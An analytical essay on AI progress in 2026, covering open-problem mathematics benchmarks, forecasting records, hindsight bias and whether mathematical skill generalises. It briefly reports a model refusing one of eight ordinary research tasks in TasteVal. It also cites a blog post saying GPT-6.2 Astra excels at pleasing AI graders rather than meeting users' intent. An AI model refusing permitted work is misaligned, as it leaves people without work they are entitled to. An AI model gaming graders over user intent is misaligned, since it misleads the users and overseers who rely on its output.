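Another way to avoid both leaked answers and saturation is to use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI launched a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems early in 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems in July. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that checks them. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had never found one of this size, but a computer can check a proposed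 table almost instantly because there are only about 223,000 pairs of rows.

When the full version launched, Epoch AI planned to run each model four times on every problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt, according to *About FrontierMath*. The models can search the web. If the verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts. Any new model can try the unsolved problems under the same rules, so each new model also adds to the record of failures. In June, however, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, which makes that record less useful to outsiders.

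The first success shows how hard it is to choose such problems well. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published a conjecture in 2019 that they could not prove, and Brian rated it "moderately interesting". In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI congratulates Kevin Barreto and Liam Price on the result. The pair were also behind the solution to Erdős Problem 728. In July Epoch AI removed the problem Brian and Larson had posed, no longer considering it notable enough. It removed two others because their verifiers might not recognize a correct solution.

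The results also depend on how one divides the credit between humans and AI. According to Epoch AI's changelog for the *FrontierMath* open problems, a team of three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix in August, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The day before, it had marked another problem, finding an equation whose solutions have the symmetries of the group M23, as solved by humans, although AI had contributed. One of the solvers said that the human and AI reasoning probably could not be sharply separated. In September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases and changed the status of several problems. It suggests counting them as AI solutions when only two categories are available, so the number of AI successes can rise without any new mathematics.

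No one can know the highest possible score, either. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of these problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect model might solve only 60 percent. *FrontierMath Erdős* mostly avoids this problem because a model can either prove or disprove a conjecture. It also covers questions that ask for a proof rather than an object.

The number of solved problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* has risen quickly since the benchmark came out. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI had solved five in its own attempts with GPT-6 Astra. The 17 include solutions by anyone, at any cost, so they are not a score for any one model.

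Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ended, since the model may have seen the published solution, and to compare all models on the remaining problems. It hasn't had to leave any out yet, because as of late October no model it had tested had training data from after June.

But leaving out solved problems distorts the comparison in another way. Removing all 17 would leave 51 and lower GPT-6 Astra's score from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51. A later model that solved five of the 51 would then appear to lead by five to zero, partly because the rule removed both problems that GPT-6 Astra solved. The same bias gave the pretested models a score of zero in First Proof's June test. As Epoch AI points out, a later model's failure on a removed problem would still be informative, because a model that can't solve what an earlier one solved is presumably weaker at mathematics.

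### Whether benchmark trends predicted the solutions of 2026

The trends gave a good idea of the direction of progress. Epoch AI staff noted in the launch announcement for the *FrontierMath* open problems that high-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 models were solving problems meant only for top experts. They thought AI would probably "soon" solve problems that no human had solved. The unit distance result followed in May, by which time Tier 4 scores were also rising fast.

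The scale of later results was much harder to foresee. On 1 September, Epoch AI concluded from its Erdős results that AI breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". Five weeks later, OpenAI released 372 results at once.

The S-shaped curve helps explain why a low score gives so little warning. With the slope of 5 from the invented tests, rising from 3 to 25 percent takes a capability gain of about 0.48, or more than ten months at 0.55 a year. Yet a quarter of the Erdős problems were solved within two months. This isn't a fair test of the trend, because the 3 percent is one model's score within Epoch AI's limits, while attempts outside the benchmark had no such limits. But because the score left out those attempts, people who wanted to know how AI would do on these problems had to account for them separately.

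Trends can also speed up. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because companies then introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. In the historical data, the rate of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. But their method for detecting such changes is unreliable. In simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time, so it couldn't by itself settle whether progress sped up again in 2026.

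A more recent forecast missed by a wide margin. *Think Fast* studied how well models work without writing out their reasoning. It measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and estimated the length at which models succeed half the time. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, with a wider plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model has nearly saturated those tasks as well.

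## How memory distorts judgments of progress

The forecast in *Think Fast* was badly wrong, and anyone can check by how much because it was published with a date. Most people who comment on AI progress have no such record, and they compare the newest model with what they remember of an older one.

Errors of memory can make progress look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose an older model answered 20 percent of someone's hard questions and a new one answers 50 percent, a gain of 30 points. If they remember the older model answering 35 percent, the gain will seem to be only 15 points. If they remember mainly its silly mistakes and guess that it answered 5 percent, the gain will seem to be 45 points.

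People also forget what they and others said about AI. Those who forget that GPT-5 found its ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 in old papers may take the next announcement at face value and overestimate the advance. People may also underestimate an advance if they forget their own doubts, because a result seems like less of a change when they remember expecting it. Psychologists have studied this second mistake for half a century.

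### Remembering a surprise as something one expected

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to recall having expected it more than they did. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group didn't learn the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

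Fischhoff asked students to estimate the probability of a British victory. Those who didn't know the ending gave it 33.8 percent on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21.3 percent among students who didn't know the ending and 38.4 percent among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate was higher in every one among students who had read that ending, by an average of 10.8 points. Three of the four endings were false, so knowing the real history can't explain the pattern.

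In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students who knew the ending guessed what other students had answered without knowing it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People apparently overestimate what others could have foreseen about as much as they overestimate what they could have foreseen themselves.

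The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes a related experiment with general-knowledge questions. Participants saw the correct answers and had to respond as they would have without them. They overestimated their chances of answering correctly on 19 of 25 questions, and on 20 of 25 in another run. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts who went looking for the unit distance counterexample would have found it. She may be right, but she formed that opinion after reading the solution, which is a reason for caution.

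These students had made no predictions that they could later misremember. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested memory using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

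When students misremembered the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened, about three-quarters of them remembered mostly higher numbers than they had given. If the errors had been random, about half would have done so. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months, a difference just short of statistical significance. These percentages are rough because many students never answered the second questionnaire. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the answers, which suggests that a student who had given such an outcome 20 percent would typically remember giving it about 61 percent. Few unlikely outcomes came true, so this estimate rests on little data.

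For outcomes that had not happened, the students should have remembered figures that were too low, but only 57 percent tended to do so, which could easily be chance. If memories of AI work similarly, hindsight bias does more to make real advances look unremarkable than to hide failed predictions. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI had little chance of proving a famous conjecture will probably remember being more hopeful after AI proves it, while someone who expected a breakthrough that never came is less likely to falsely remember having doubted it.

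### How well the experiments hold up

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 66 percent of the time. With no effect, this would happen 50 percent of the time. The other two attempts, in 2024 and 2025, also examined symptoms of depression, and both failed to replicate the 1975 result.

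Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge research findings after learning them. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a smaller effect of 0.40 among 608 people. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, reports that later studies have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings. The bias is probably real, but the two failures are a reason to doubt that it always appears as reliably as in 1975.

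None of these experiments was about AI. Their findings probably extend to forecasts about AI, since the original effect appeared for a war, a near-riot, two patients in therapy and a president's travels. It is less certain that they extend to memories of older models, because recalling what a machine could do is different from recalling one's own forecast. People may plausibly remember older models as worse or better than they were, but these experiments did not test that.

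### Tasks that stop counting as intelligent

People can remember an older model perfectly and still underrate a new one by changing the standard they judge it by. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the "AI effect" as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. The opposite is the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which people imagine intelligence in a program that has little. Alan Turing anticipated both in a 1948 report, where he wrote that people who understand a machine well enough to predict its behavior feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it.

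Arithmetic is an early example. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that once calculating machines made perfect arithmetic widely available, people stopped treating it as a mark of intelligence, and it became less common in intelligence tests. People came to see chess the same way. When IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that this was brute force rather than understanding. *AI Evaluation* (2014) uses the term "AI effect" to describe how people often stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a machine has solved it without full-fledged intelligence.

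*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes both the complaint that people move the goalposts whenever a machine passes a test and the reply that new tests may reflect a better understanding of intelligence. Chess supports the reply. Many people had assumed that a machine that could beat Kasparov could also do much else, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Dropping chess as a test of general intelligence corrected that assumption.

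Scott Aaronson's complaint about a "neverending shell game" is fair to some sceptics and unfair to others, and their earlier statements help show which. Someone who dismisses the unit distance result because the model only found a counterexample has a stronger case if they said before May 2026 that counterexamples wouldn't impress them.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested how news of AI's advances changes people's standards. In their study, described in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that seemed distinctively human, such as morality and having a personality. Santoro and Monin had also predicted lower ratings for abilities that people share with AI, such as using logic,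 but they didn't find them.

This experiment did test judgments made in response to AI, but it supports only part of the usual story. Readers placed more value on what machines lacked, but no less on what machines could do. Santoro and Monin also asked what makes people human, which is a slightly different question from what counts as intelligent, and they ran the experiment when models were far weaker. A mathematician who sees a model solve the main problem in their field might react differently.

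People may also misjudge a model because they expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for it too. The preregistered experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) test whether people evaluate AI by the features of a task that matter for humans. If they do, a model that fails at something a child can do will seem hopeless at anything harder, even if it isn't. A natural inference is that people who later remember mainly those failures would underrate what the older model did well.

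### A limitation with a date on it

For some abilities, people can check a record instead of relying on memory. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, claimed that the best language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought this had probably been true at the time, but that the best AI systems were now close to human performance. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he is not a neutral judge.

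Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of AI bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
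| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

De Neufville was right about 2025, when the professionals had their largest leads over the bots. The bots were further behind in the middle of 2025 than in 2024, then nearly caught up within a year, but a person looking back from today might imagine that they improved steadily. Some of the movement may be due to luck or to differences in the questions between seasons.

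The summer 2026 gap between bots and professionals is far too small to be significant, but professionals still took the top four places on a leaderboard of individuals. Without the scores, it would be easy to conclude wrongly that bots could always forecast about this well, or that they have now overtaken the best people.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

A written forecast similarly preserves what someone expected. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

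| What they predicted | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
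| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's error on FrontierMath is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems in June 2026. If models scored no points on the faulty problems, 94 percent on the corrected test would correspond to about 54 percent on the test as it stood when he made his forecast. That is still far above the 32 percent he predicted, and three months of the year remain.

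AI results mostly exceeded the forecasts, by decades in the case of the mathematics survey. If hype had inflated expectations in general, most results would have fallen short. An individual announcement can still exaggerate, as Kevin Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems did, even though most forecasters were underestimating AI at the time.

The forecasts in the table are also not fully independent of one another. Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his numbers halfway between the faster and slower trends. If the faster trend continued, that choice could make his forecasts for both mathematics and programming too low. Several errors in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors.

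Another group came much closer on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7. The group predicted 60 percent on a test of computer use, where the result was 72.6, and its forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. These errors fit Todd's conclusion that people underestimated AI, but the FrontierMath forecast shows that a good short-range forecast was possible.

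Written forecasts prevent people from misremembering what they predicted, but how surprising an advance looks still depends on which predictions someone chooses to score. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the AI of the first ChatGPT years with what 352 AI scientists had predicted six years earlier about 32 milestones, and judged the experts "just right" overall. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, however, concluded that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

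### Those who expected too much

AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades what it calls the loudest public predictions, gives a much less flattering picture of optimists. By 4 September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025.
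- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only one of the five predictions to come true was a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Predictions often get attention because they are extreme, so the well-known ones are a poor sample of what people expected. A missed deadline can also mean either a short delay or a completely wrong forecast. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He may have been too optimistic himself about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

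Extreme predictions sometimes come true. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". That mistake is relevant to Marcus's later criticism of OpenAI's disclosure, but it doesn't make the missing information less important.

### Replacing memory with records

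*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might help. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise. For the October release, one could ask whether 20 results from OpenAI's 4,000 problems would have seemed surprisingly few. Someone who would have found 20 just as unsurprising as 372 had no clear expectation, and shouldn't claim to have foreseen the release.

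Saved transcripts are better evidence than imagination. A useful transcript includes the full prompt, the date, the exact model version and any tools the model could use. People tend to save brilliant or ridiculous answers, so a folder of favourites can be as misleading as memory. Saving every tenth conversation would give a fairer picture, as would asking each new model the same questions and keeping all the answers. Xiaolei Wu's failed attempts on Thompson's group would be much more informative if readers could see the prompts and how long ChatGPT worked on each.

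Before a release, people can also write down what they expect, with a probability and a deadline. The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. For an event given probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of the Millennium kind by December 2027. His score is 0.93², or about 0.86. If he had misremembered his forecast as 30 percent, he would have given himself 0.49. One bad score proves little, since events with a 7 percent chance happen about one time in 14, but a long series of forecasts shows whether someone's probabilities can be trusted.

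Whether a correct prediction is evidence of progress depends partly on its wording. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts that the report will grade next year. One is specific enough to be proved false: after a month of working for customers, an AI agent will fail at new tasks half as often as before, with the same underlying model. By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose's prediction that some company would soon claim to have created artificial general intelligence. A company can make that claim whatever its models can do, so the prediction could come true without any technical progress.

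If older models stay available, people can check their memories by rerunning them, as Huang did with GPT-5.5 Pro on the sum-product conjecture. The original software around the model has to stay available too. If a company adds search or a better harness to an old chatbot, a user who goes back to it won't be testing the system they remember.

Even when both models are available, readers may be more generous to an answer if they know it came from the newer one, a bias that blind comparison can reduce. First Proof already hides the systems' names from its referees, but it has not yet had them grade an unchanged older model's answers alongside its successor's. Researchers could collect answers from both models to 20 new problems, remove the names, shuffle each pair and ask specialists which answer is better. If the models were equally good, the newer one would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons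 only about 2 percent of the time. Writing style might still reveal which model wrote an answer, and a confident tone might impress the specialists more than it should, so they would also need to check whether each answer is correct.

The same study could measure errors in people's memory of AI, which none of the hindsight experiments did. Before seeing any answers, people who had used the older model regularly would write down how many of the 20 problems they thought it could solve. If they guessed four and it solved nine, they remembered it as worse than it was. Too high a guess would mean they had forgotten its limits.

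## Whether success in mathematics shows broader ability

When OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May 2026, it said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or given software for searching through proof strategies. The company argued that a model that can keep a long argument coherent, connect distant fields and satisfy expert reviewers has abilities that are also useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine.

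Gary Marcus thinks success in mathematics doesn't prove broader ability. After the October release, he wrote that outsiders had "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math", since the model might have succeeded because it was trained in a field where a program can check the answers.

Both could be right about how OpenAI trained its models. In its statement, OpenAI ruled out a separate system for mathematics but didn't say how much of the general model's training consisted of practice on proofs that a program graded.

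### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make the same prediction about programming, because a program can test code almost as easily as it can check a proof. Their predictions differ for work that is slow or difficult to check.

| Kind of work | How people find out whether it is good | If general reasoning improved | If graded practice explains the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and code | A program checks it in minutes | Large gain | Large gain |
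| Laboratory designs | Someone makes and tests them | Large gain | Smaller gain |
| Choosing what to study | Experts give opinions, or people wait years | Large gain | Little or no gain |

Skill in mathematics may also carry over in part to other work, and the question is then how much. A model that practises on proofs may learn to look for its own mistakes and to abandon an approach that isn't working, and those habits would help with almost any task.

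### Experiments with a score to improve

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design AI research experiments and draw conclusions from the results. They wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept the details secret. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the results, which largely keeps programming skill out of the comparison. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on the chip or 120 hours in total.

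Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. With 24 experts and eight tasks, that standard is the best of about three people, which is easier to meet than the best of 24.

The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert used all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, equivalent to taking about 17 hours instead of 40. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, so its figure comes from the other seven. Its attempts cost $282 on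 average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

TasteVal is good evidence that models' abilities extend beyond mathematics. It is weaker evidence against Marcus, because a program could score every submission, typically in under 10 minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method on four tasks and ran two Claude models again. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts had been able to see their scores, so these lower figures are biased against the models.

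The comparison between the two models is more informative. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both could see their scores, and about 9.5 times as efficient when neither could. If the newer model's advantage depended on having a score to improve, its lead should have shrunk when the scores were hidden. This supports OpenAI's explanation only weakly, because four tasks leave a wide margin of error and both models may have been trained on similar tasks with visible scores.

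In the transcripts, the best experts started by repeating an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A model could practise on proofs without ever learning to allow for chance variation, because a proof's validity doesn't change when someone checks it again.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from people.

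Anthropic itself does not interpret Opus 5.5's abilities very broadly. The company wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Its internal measures also did not show that AI had led to a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

### Choosing what to study

Researchers have to decide which projects are worth starting before they design experiments, and no program can grade that decision. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of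 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the same proposal as the researcher in 55 of 92 pairs, or 60 percent. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would do so 77 percent of the time. A model that guessed at random would have about a 4 percent chance of doing at least that well as Fable 5, but if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have done so about half the time. Fable 5 probably wasn't only guessing, because its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to think. Extra computing has helped many models in mathematics, but Fable 5 was the only model it helped in both versions of this test.

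Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question. Baig and colleagues found that the models struggled partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. This bias lowered accuracy most when both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 percent. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the other 18 pairs, the models' accuracy on them rose by 17 percentage points.

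Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Each score in the original test had a margin of error of about 10 points, so a score slightly below 50 percent means much the same as one slightly above. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. If that ability came with better judgment about research in general, one would expect GPT-6.2 Astra to score above chance.

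The human standard also has weaknesses. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to talk to each other. One of the study's authors accepted that comparing the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion would be more precise. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal. And because the researcher's preference counts as the correct answer, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

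In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead judged models' proposals against what researchers went on to publish. They gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025, had them propose new work in four areas of computer science, including code generation, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026. The models identified the broad directions about as well as people did, but were far worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. This standard rewards predicting what a field will do, which isn't always what it should do, so it too would penalize a good idea that nobody else had.

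When success in AI safety research is measurable, models do much better. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten failures of language models, such as deception, for which they had numerical tests. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Marcus's explanation predicts this contrast with TASTE, because the subject is the same and the main difference is whether the model can find out how well it is doing. But the agents could also try many ideas and keep the best, while a model taking TASTE only gave an opinion. Experienced researchers might also do better at experimenting than at ranking proposals they had read for 10 minutes.

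### Proteins, games and users' wishes

Laboratory science is an intermediate case. A protein either sticks to its target or doesn't, but finding out requires making the protein. A company therefore can't grade millions of attempts during training as cheaply as it can with proofs.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models usually do this work. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News, summarizing a report in Nature, said about 11 percent of the designs bound their targets. If each design independently had that chance, a laboratory testing 20 would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that bound its target.

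This result favours OpenAI's explanation, since training a model only to write proofs should not make it good at designing proteins. But specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so GPT-6.2 was not solely responsible for the result. Giving an older language model the same specialized tools and targets would show how much GPT-6.2 added. The higher success rates that Anthropic reported for its Claude models don't show this, because those models designed proteins for other targets.

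SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), based on independent biology tests, describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step change. SecureBio was looking for abilities that people could misuse, so its tests might miss improvements in designing useful proteins. Several of the earlier models were also very recent, which left little time for a large change.

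ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, tests breadth in another way. Its makers expected that even a model that could finish a game would need far more moves than a person. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra matched or beat people on this measure. That result is hard to attribute to practice on proofs alone. But a player can tell when it has completed a level, so a program can grade games too.

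Most users care more about whether a model understands what they want than about its success in mathematics. The blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. One would expect this behaviour from a model trained heavily on automatically graded work, but it could have other causes, and the description is one writer's impression.

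### A proof that nobody understands

In December 2026, De Toffoli and Duede raised a different objection, about the achievement itself. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that a proof should be something people can understand and share. Like the Fields medallists in September, they point out that proving a theorem used to require insight. They add that a reader could check such a proof without taking anyone's word for it. When only a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians can be certain that the theorem is true and still not know why.

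The mathematician David Bessis made a related point in the spring, before the most famous results, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it. Those definitions later became part of a 700-page book by other people. He complains that mathematicians reward whoever proves the hardest theorems and give no credit for definitions.

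These are good reasons to care about more than whether a theorem is true. We can learn much less about the model from them, because a result's value to mathematics is separate from the ability needed to find it. The Riemann hypothesis would have been just as hard for Claude and Levent Alpöge to prove if nobody ever learned anything from their proof. The ten forgotten solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025 were useful to mathematicians, but finding them didn't show that the model could solve an open problem.

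Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them without that assumption, so "empty" is also too strong a word for the proof's value.

Understanding can also come later. Thomas Bloom judges an AI proof partly by whether it has taught people something new about the problem. For the unit distance result, he answered "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory was much more useful for such questions than anyone had suspected. Mathematicians soon simplified and extended that proof, as they later did with the faster method of multiplying matrices. Both proofs were short, but the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is so long that people may need years to extract its main ideas, even with AI's help.

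De Toffoli and Duede's argument bears on the model's abilities in that explaining a proof well is itself a skill, and a program can't grade it as reliably as it can check each step. In October, First Proof's referees still found the writing weak even when the mathematics was correct, which fits the explanation that models improve through graded practice. Bessis's account of his own work suggests that solving an open problem doesn't show that a model could have invented the concepts needed to state it, because the problem comes with its definitions already in place. Skill at proving theorems therefore doesn't automatically extend even to the rest of mathematics.

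### How far the gain carries over

Whether progress in mathematics carries over to other work seems to depend more on how easily people can check that work than on its subject. If a new model solves twice as many open problems as the last one, it is reasonable to expect it to be better at programming and at experiments with a clear score. We can also expect some improvement in laboratory design, but the evidence is weaker and some of the progress there comes from specialized tools. Solving more open problems is a poor reason to trust the model more when it recommends a research project or a business strategy.

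Models may still be improving at such work, because TASTE is too small to detect anything but a very large change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 350 pairs for each model, or perhaps fewer if both models judged the same pairs. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment with hidden scores gives some reason to think that newer models improve even without a score to guide them.

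A better test would compare models' choices with how the projects turned out. Researchers could ask an older and a newer model to choose one proposal from each of several pairs, then fund both projects in every pair. A year later, specialists would judge the results without knowing which projects the models had picked. This would be expensive, and the specialists would still disagree about some of the results, but a model would no longer be penalized for disagreeing with the experts at the start.
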